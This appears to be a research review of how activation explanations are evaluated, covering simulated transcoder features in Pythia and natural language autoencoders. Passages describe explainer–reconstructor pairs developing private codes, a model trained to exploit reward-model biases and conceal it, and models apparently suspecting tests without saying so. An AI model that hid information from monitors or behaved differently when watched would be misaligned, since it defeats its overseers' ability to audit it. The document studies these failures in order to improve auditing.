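1. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature from texts that activate it.
2. Another model, Llama 3 8B, read one explanation and the text and rated from 0 to 9 how strongly the last token matched. The raw prediction was the average of the ten ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one.
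3. A calibration step turned this average into a predicted activation.
4. A program kept the 32 largest predictions and set the others to zero. The transcoder's decoder turned them into an output for the layer, and the rest of the network ran as usual.

Calibration was necessary because the simulator greatly overestimated how often features are highly active. Paulo and Belrose used quantile normalisation, which keeps the order of a feature's predictions but gives them the same distribution as its true activations. For example, a prediction at the 99.95th percentile of a feature's predictions is replaced with the 99.95th percentile of its true activations. The average feature is active on only one in 1,024 tokens, so calibration sets nearly all its predictions to zero.

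They measured the resulting loss, which is higher when the model is worse at predicting the next token, and compared it with the loss of earlier versions of Pythia saved during training.

| What replaces the MLP | Share of training data behind a version with similar loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its true activations | 25% |
| Transcoder with simulated, calibrated activations | 10–15% |
| Sparse output set to zero | About the same as with simulated activations |
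| Transcoder with simulated, uncalibrated activations | Barely any |

The comparison with earlier versions is approximate, because Pythia's loss on these texts did not fall steadily during training. The comparison with zero matters more, because a simulator that always predicted "inactive", regardless of the explanation, would have done almost as well.

Replacing only some of the features did not change this conclusion. Compared with setting the same share of features to zero, replacing the features with the best explanation scores gave a slightly lower loss, while replacing randomly chosen features gave a higher one. An experiment with a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activations gave similar results.

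The number of predictions required limited how much data Paulo and Belrose could use for calibration. Predicting every feature for 10,000 texts took 327 million predictions, yet the average feature is active at the last token of only about ten of those texts. Calibration with 1,000 texts worked much worse. When they instead took the target distribution from the test texts' own activations, the simulated features did better than zero. This result suggests that more data would help, although the method can't be used in practice because it requires the true activations. They expect that 100,000 texts would be enough to do better than zero, but they didn't have the resources to check.

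### How adequate explanations fail together

Suppose a feature's activation is 1 on one token in 1,024 and 0 on the rest. Its explanation applies to 80% of the active tokens and, wrongly, to 20% of the inactive ones. The last row of the table uses two constant predictions, the best one for tokens the explanation applies to and the best one for the rest.

| | Sample with half active tokens | Ordinary text |
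|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 0.4% |
| R² | 0.36 | 0.002 |

The explanation looks adequate on the balanced sample but is almost useless for reconstruction. Predicting 1 wherever the explanation applies gives about 205 times the squared error of always predicting 0.

Calibration by quantile normalisation removes most of the false positives but can't identify which tokens are active. It makes the number of positive predictions equal the number of active tokens. If a share *h* of these predictions is right, a share 1 − *h* of the active tokens is missed, and there are as many false positives as missed tokens. The squared error is therefore 2(1 − *h*) times the error of always predicting 0, so the simulator does better than always predicting 0 only if more than half of its positive predictions are right. If it can't rank the active tokens above the others that match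 the explanation, *h* is 0.4% and the error is nearly twice that of always predicting 0.

This effect is worse when thousands of features contribute to the same output. Paulo and Belrose found that the explanations correctly identified inactive features about 80% of the time. With 32,768 features, a 20% error rate produces roughly 6,500 false positives per token, when only 32 features should be active. Even 99% accuracy on inactive features would leave about ten times as many false positives as active features.

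Paulo and Belrose therefore confirm that false positives are the main cause when predictions are uncalibrated. After calibration, missed activations also matter, because the step that sets false positives to zero removes many correct predictions as well.

A related experiment by EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, measured these errors separately. It used a sparse autoencoder on Google's Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time. Llama 3.1 8B, the simulator, correctly identified 42% of the active features and about 90% of the inactive ones. F1 was 0.24 on samples that contained all the active features but only 1,000 inactive ones. At the same error rates, including all the inactive features would lower F1 to about 0.003. Raising the simulator's threshold did not solve the problem. When it had to be more than 99.9% confident, it still selected about 170 features,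 which included only about 1% of the active ones.

Finding every active feature was less important. The researchers restored much of the model's performance using the true activations of fewer than half of the active features, provided they were the strongest ones. When they chose active features at random, they needed most of them. Predicting how strongly a feature is active was also difficult. The correlation between predicted and true values was at most 0.21, even when they tested only active features.

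The Othello trees passed a similar substitution test, but theirs was easier. The trees replaced only neurons with an R² above 0.7 and used predicates taken from the true state of the board. The Pythia explanations had to cover every feature in the layer, including many with poor explanations.

### Rules and simulated descriptions compared

Writing a description costs little in any format. Boggust and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o-mini could describe about 320,000 GPT-2 features for $65 with semantic regexes, and for $54 or $68 with the two methods that write sentences. In an earlier post, EleutherAI put the cost of explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 to $8,500, depending on the model. The costs of applying the descriptions differ far more.

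| | Skip-gram rules | Python programs | Semantic regexes | Simulated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of applying | Low, once the input features are known | Low | A language-model call, except for exact strings | A language-model call for every feature and token |
| Who can check a prediction | A program | A program | A program for exact strings, otherwise a person or model | A person or model, who may disagree about the wording |
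| What they cover | Outputs of attention heads, most readably in the first layer | Where heads attend | Features that depend on words, categories and contexts | Any feature that a sentence can describe |
| Typical error | Missed exceptions, especially in later layers | Poor fit for a substantial fraction of heads | Too terse or too broad a category | False positives, and missed activations after calibration |

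A short rule usually applies to fewer tokens than a one-sentence description, but for rarely active features that can be an advantage. For the feature that is active on one token in 1,024, suppose a narrow rule finds only 40% of the active tokens, but 90% of the tokens it selects are active. Predicting 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise gives 64% of the error of always predicting 0, whereas the broad explanation that found 80% of the active tokens gave 205 times that error. Friedman and colleagues did not put their rules into the running network, so it is still unknown whether real skip-gram rules would have this advantage. A program could test this without calling a language model.

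## When the reconstructor is a language model

A decision tree adds only the numbers at its leaves to an explanation. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are at the other extreme. Their explainer and reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The explanation can be any text of up to about 500 tokens, so it can describe things that nobody thought to put on a list of predicates. But the reconstructor also has its own knowledge, which makes it harder to tell how much of a good score is due to the explanation.

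### How the two models learn

The explainer receives the activation vector *h* at a point in its prompt where there would normally be a word, and the reconstructor turns the resulting text *z* into a predicted vector *R*(*z*). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1 and train both models to minimise the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

the squared distance between the true and predicted vectors.

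If training starts from plain copies, the explainer writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation as an input. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each. The explainer learns to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the descriptions. This usually gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude never sees the activations, so at this stage the explainer is learning to imitate guesses based on the text.

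The explainer and the reconstructor are then trained together. The explainer writes several texts for an activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with the lowest reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the activations from the new texts. A penalty keeps the explainer's wording close to what it was after the warm start. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds roughly the same amount to the FVE, which reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished systems. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

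This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The readable English therefore comes from the warm start and the penalty, not from the reconstruction reward.

### The original checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by rewriting the explanations and measuring how much the FVE fell. Paraphrasing them, translating them into French or shuffling their paragraphs lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening them to two or three sentences lowered it much more, as did rewriting them to remove contradictions. The researchers expected these larger drops because both changes remove information. But two contradictory claims cannot both be true, so the drop after removing contradictions suggests that the reconstructor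 was getting useful information from false claims.

They also used Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick out claims about the input text and judge whether they were true. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. One explanation, for example, named a source that was never mentioned in the input passage on Korean history. Deleting true claims raised the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated false claims. Both patterns were noisy, so the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

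Šekrst and Geld point out that we would expect this ordering if the reconstructor responded only to how close a claim is to the right topic, because true claims are closest on average, followed by related false ones and then unrelated ones. They also note that all the deleted claims were about the input, so the experiment did not test any claim about what the model was doing with it.

Their example is an explanation with two parts. The first lists apologetic words, such as "sorry", that produce the activation, and the second is a claim that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The list alone may be enough for the reconstructor to predict the right vector. If so, replacing the second part with a false account of the activation's purpose would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the prediction. This argument concerns what the score can establish and leaves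 open how often real explanations fail in this way.

### Testing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much reconstruction depends on individual claims. He took a released NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B and replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one. The unedited explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is the score for reconstructions paired with the wrong activations and 1 is perfect.

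When Dingeto changed 1,517 claims, only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05, and 4.2% lowered it by more than 0.02. Dingeto treats these figures as lower bounds, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Simple probes recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general topic. The explainer therefore probably supplied many details that were not in the activations.

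*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reaches a similar result by comparing whole explanations. The NLA's own reconstructor turns two candidate explanations into vectors, and the test picks the one whose vector is closer to the true activation. It picked the right explanation in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other activations, but only 60.2% of the time when the alternative was the same explanation with one claim changed. The second figure comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% interval of 47% to 73% includes chance.

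Rewording an explanation affected the reconstruction far more than making one of its claims false. Edits that made a claim false, such as one that only replaced "trademark" with "copyright", increased the angle between the predicted and true activations by an average of 0.06°. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78°.

One claim has such a small effect because changing a token moves the reconstructor's prediction only slightly, and almost at right angles to the existing error. The predictions were already about 22° away from the true activations, and changing one token moved a prediction by about 1.6°. The new error is then the angle whose cosine is cos 22° × cos 1.6°, or about 22.06°.

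This also affects how to read Dingeto's percentages, because both studies used an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, explanations of other conversations had an error of about 46°. If that error counts as 0 on Dingeto's scale, an increase of 0.06° lowers the score by roughly 0.001, about a fifteenth of his lowest threshold. The comparison is rough because the texts were different, but it suggests that a claim can influence the reconstruction and still fail his test because it is one of many. The low percentages are stronger evidence that the score cannot verify details than that the details contribute nothing.

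The 60.2% figure has a different weakness because the paper assumes that the NLA's own explanation is true and the edited version is false. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that 93% of the claims made by a released NLA for the same model were unsupported by the source text. If the original claim was already false, both claims are false, and even a perfect judge of truth would have no reason to prefer the original. A fairer test would use only claims that someone has checked against the conversation.

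### Private codes where the truth is known

Dingeto tested whether false claims can act as a code by training small NLAs on texts made by filling the blanks in a fixed template, so that he could compute exactly which claims were true. In all five standard training runs, the explainer and reconstructor developed private codes. For the affected blanks, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on was 0.30 to 0.80 higher than the share that were true.

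Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the explainer's output. For the coded blanks, the share of claims that mattered fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims still mattered, so the drop was not simply due to a weaker reconstructor. One code used a blank whose real value came later in the text than the point where he took the activation. The activation could not have contained that value, so the false word must have carried other information.

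The evidence on released systems is more reassuring but narrower. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* measured how far the reconstruction moved when a model outside the pair paraphrased the explanation. The median movement was 2.1% of the distance to another activation's explanation, compared with 15.2% when the same words were shuffled. About 5% of the paraphrases moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of that distance, for no visible reason.

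Paraphrasing an explanation changes its words but keeps its claims, so it can expose a code that depends on exact wording but will miss one that depends on the claims themselves. Suppose an explainer mentions a king whenever a text is about taxes. A French translation of the explanation will still mention a king, so the reconstructor can infer that the text is about taxes. Finding such a code requires both checking whether the king is in the text and using a reconstructor that was not trained alongside the explainer.

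### Whether training makes false claims more common

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims was substantial but stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues repeated the training procedure on three open models and found that it rose. They used a language model to split each explanation into separate claims and compare them with the source text. During training, unsupported claims rose by up to 11 percentage points, both as a share of all claims and as a share of the explanation's text. After training, 78% to 84% of claims were unsupported.

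Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and what they call confabulation. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the confabulation index averages the growth in unsupported claims with the growth in writing defects, such as repetition and unfinished sentences. Anthropic's researchers also saw the writing get worse during training, so that part of the result is undisputed.

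The disagreement about false claims may come from differences in the models, the judges or the definitions. Anthropic tested its own Claude models and counted claims that were verifiably false. Lek and colleagues tested smaller models and counted any claim the source did not support, even if it did not contradict the text. They also cite a study in which claims became less plausible during training. In that study, NLAs with different warm starts reached similar reconstruction accuracy, but their explanations differed in plausibility. False claims can therefore become more common in small open models trained this way, but Anthropic's results do not show this for Claude.

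Explanations nevertheless became more informative. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A separate model answered a question about one text, given only that text's explanation or only the other text's explanation. After the warm start, the text's own explanation typically made the correct answer two to three times as probable as the other text's explanation did. Within a few hundred training steps, this ratio rose to between three and eleven. An explanation can therefore convey who lent the book and still invent other details.

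### What squared error cannot reward

Lek and colleagues argue that squared error ignores some of the information in an explanation. When *h* and the prediction *u* both have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2*h*·*u*. Suppose an explanation is compatible with several activations whose mean is *μ*. The average error is then 2 − 2*μ*·*u*, which is smallest when *u* points in the same direction as *μ*. The lowest possible error is

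2 − 2‖*μ*‖,

so information about the activation improves the reward only if it makes the mean longer.

In their example, an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The last two rows of the table extend the example.

| What the explanation conveys | Remaining activations | Length of the mean | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | 0 | 2 |
| It is horizontal | Right, left | 0 | 2 |
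| It points right or up | Right, up | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Both of these facts | Right | 1 | 0 |

Telling the reconstructor that the activation is horizontal rules out half the possibilities but adds no reward, because right and left cancel out. The same fact is valuable if the reconstructor has already been told that the activation points right or up. Greedy regression trees similarly miss predicates that matter only in combination.

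Lek and colleagues developed Flow-NLA to reward this kind of information. Its reconstructor receives the explanation and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and has to remove the noise. Suppose the noisy vector lies halfway between right and up. Without an explanation, the best guess is a compromise. If the explanation conveys that the activation is horizontal, the reconstructor can rule out "up". The reward sums these improvements over many noise levels.

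The table shows the percentage of claims that the source text did not support.

| Model | Squared error | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The explanations were about as useful as before for classifying the source text. They were less useful on two models, and more useful on one, for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

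This is a clear improvement, but most claims are still unsupported. The argument about the mean shows why some true information may go unrewarded, but it does not explain why false claims become more common or why the new reward limits them. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA can still reward unsupported wording, and that differences in how they ran the systems make it hard to attribute the improvement to the new objective alone. The reconstructor also receives part of the activation, so its accuracy is not comparable with that of a text-only reconstructor.

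### How much the nearby text can supply

An explanation that quotes the input lets the reconstructor recompute part of the activation. To measure how much of the activation could be recovered this way, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the input and no explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64.

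They compared this with about 0.8 for an NLA variant whose explainer received the activations at 12 consecutive positions. The longest passage this variant copied from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, against 2.8 for their ordinary NLA. If the 12 tokens alone leave 36% of the variance unexplained and the explanation leaves 20%, the explanation removes a little under half of the remaining error, a much smaller gain than a score of 0.8 suggests.

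The result is less damaging for ordinary NLAs, which copy less. Bazzani and Mossing did not consider copying a major problem even for the variant, because the variant did about as well as the ordinary NLA on most of their tests. However, to interpret an FVE of 0.7 for any NLA, a reader needs to know how well the same model can reconstruct the activation from a short quotation.

They also found that better reconstruction does not always make explanations more useful. They followed 12 training runs, three for each of four versions of the method. Every score improved during the first 100 steps, but two then declined while the reconstruction reward kept rising. One measured whether the explanation named a plausible method for solving a maths problem that the model had to answer immediately. The other measured whether a reader could infer the historical period of a book excerpt. Some scores kept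 improving, including one for finding a secret word that the model had learned to conceal.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training replaces facts that help an auditor with facts that help the reconstructor more. If so, the version with the highest FVE may not be the best to use, and developers should choose when to stop training by testing the explanations on the tasks they care about.

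### The case for a strong reconstructor

The advantage of an open vocabulary is clearest when investigators do not know what to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply, and even before the prompt's most obvious cue, a reference to vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. A tree could have tested for this only if someone had already thought of the predicate "the user's first language seems to be Russian".

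NLAs also helped in a more controlled audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained this model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. Auditing agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the target's training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

The explainer in this test began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained knowledge of the biases. Its texts could reveal that knowledge even when the activation being explained did not contain it. This makes no difference to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it weakens the result as evidence about single activations. The result also depended on the layer, as NLAs for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the general idea of exploiting reward models.

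Interventions provide stronger evidence that the texts refer to something the model uses. In the rhyming example, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with related words. They reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to Claude's activation, which changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, although it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer already known to be involved in planning. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits find directions that influence the output but argue that this does not show whether the state is a plan, a belief or something else.

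The same question arises when NLAs suggest that a model suspects it is being tested. The explanations indicated this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those evaluations the model never mentioned it. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing only how artificial a prompt looks would behave the same way.

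Bazzani and Mossing give another argument for NLAs. Qwen3-8B usually predicted a writer's age group, native language or historical period more accurately from the NLA's explanations than from the text itself. The activations seem to contain information that the model cannot readily output when prompted. The explanations may offer less of an advantage for stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

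These successes support using NLAs to generate hypotheses, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend. They look for recurring themes and check them by other means. Šekrst and Geld observe that these checks are hardest for claims about hidden goals and unspoken beliefs, the ones auditors most want to verify.

### Comparing the remedies

An independent reconstructor is the simplest remedy to add to an existing system. It can reveal that an explainer relies on conventions that only the reconstructor it was trained with can decode. Using a frozen reconstructor throughout training would also stop the two models from developing new conventions together. But the explainer could still learn which false phrases produce good reconstructions, so someone would still have to check whether its claims are true.

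Rewarding the explainer for claims that affect the reconstruction does not solve this. Dingeto tried two versions of such a reward. Both raised the score used for training, but mainly because the explainer restructured its sentences. He found no improvement in a separate test of individual claims.

Bazzani and Mossing rewarded factual accuracy directly. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each explanation with the source text and with sampled continuations of it, then scored the explanation from 1 to 9. Adding this reward for 50 steps at the end of training made the explanations substantially more accurate. The only clear loss was that the explainer became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had added to the activations.

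Using the reward throughout training made the explanations vague. One source text described a Korean language event with prizes from Cornell. The ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA trained with the reward throughout described an "academic event", probably at a university. Leaving out the university's name avoids a false claim but tells the reader less. The reward also doesn't cover claims about the model's internal state, because the judge cannot check them.

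*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* suggests rewarding explanations that favour a true account over a closely matched false one. This targets the failure the paper found. It requires a reliable source of true and false accounts, and nobody has reported testing it.

Dingeto's preferred remedy, RECAP, trains the model under study so that simple linear predictors can read chosen facts from one of its layers. In the template experiments, new NLAs trained on such models described the chosen facts almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared.

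Results on Pythia 160M, a small language model, were mixed. When the NLA stated that a word occurred in the text, it was right 44% of the time with RECAP and 6% without it. Linear probes did much better than the NLA's text. Given one true and one false claim about the chosen words, a probe scored the true one higher 96.5% of the time, up from 82.3%. Dingeto also simulated an adversary who chose false words to get the best reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a false word, but the probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time.

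RECAP requires developers to choose the facts in advance and keep training the model to preserve them, so it cannot explain an existing model without changing it. It also shows only what the model stores, not whether the model uses it. When Dingeto altered the activations that contained the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.

### Testing a tree as the reconstructor

The remaining remedy is to limit the reconstructor to a linear map, a tree or a rule list. No published study appears to have compared these with a language model at reconstructing activations from the same explanations. The Othello trees came closest, but each predicted a single number from facts that a program had computed. Benara and colleagues applied a linear formula to a language model's answers, but they predicted brain activity.

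A direct test could use activations from Qwen2.5-7B, for which a released NLA already exists. The explanation would be a list of answers to a fixed set of, say, 300 yes-or-no questions about the text. There would be two versions of these answers:

- **Truthful answers.** A separate model answers from the text alone, and people check a sample.
- **Trained answers.** An explainer sees the activation and learns to answer in whatever way gives the best reconstruction.

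Each version would go to five reconstructors: a linear map, small trees, rule lists, a large random forest and a language model. The forest is included to separate the effect of flexibility from the effect of knowing language. Like the small trees, it has no prior knowledge of language, but it can combine the answers in much more complicated ways.

A single small tree would be a poor choice for a whole vector. Suppose the activations vary equally and independently along 100 directions, following a normal distribution in each. Splitting one direction at its mean explains 64% of the variance along it. A tree with four tests on every path would therefore explain only about 4 × 0.64/100, or 2.5%, of the total. It would be better to fit one small tree to each of the directions along which the activations vary most. A reader would then have many trees to understand, so the results should show FVE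 against the total number of leaves.

Suppose the truthful answers give an FVE of 0.20 with the small trees, 0.30 with the forest and 0.45 with the language model (these figures are invented). Keeping the trees small would then lower the FVE by 0.10 compared with the forest. The further 0.15 gained with the language model would be a rough estimate of what its knowledge adds.

If the trained answers raised the trees' FVE from 0.20 to 0.35, the next step would be to count how many answers had become false. The explainer could also encode information in its answers for a tree to decode, so a simple reconstructor would not by itself ensure that the answers are true. The experiment would show whether such codes are less common or easier to detect with a tree than with a language model.

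The test would need several controls:

| Control | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Give each reconstructor the answers for a different text | How much of the score does not depend on having the right explanation |
| Shuffle the activations among the texts and refit | How much the reconstructor can memorise |
| Reconstruct from the last 12 tokens alone | How much a short quotation would achieve |
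| Fit a second reconstructor to truthful answers, then give it the trained ones | Whether the trained answers rely on a private code |
| Flip one answer at a time | Which answers affect the reconstruction, and whether those answers are true |
| Put the reconstructions into the running model and compare the result with two kinds of ablation | Whether the errors matter to the model's output |

Restricting the reconstructor would be worthwhile if small trees with truthful answers explained a useful share of the variance, preserved much of the model's output, and made false answers easy to find. If the small trees explained only a few percent of the variance while the forest did well, the small trees would be the problem. If the forest also did poorly, missing predicates would be the likely cause, and an NLA's open vocabulary would then be an advantage.

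The two methods could also work together. If an NLA's explanations repeatedly mention that a user seems to be a native Russian speaker, researchers could add "Is the user a native Russian speaker?" to the list of questions, have a separate model answer it for new texts, and see whether the answers improve the trees' predictions.
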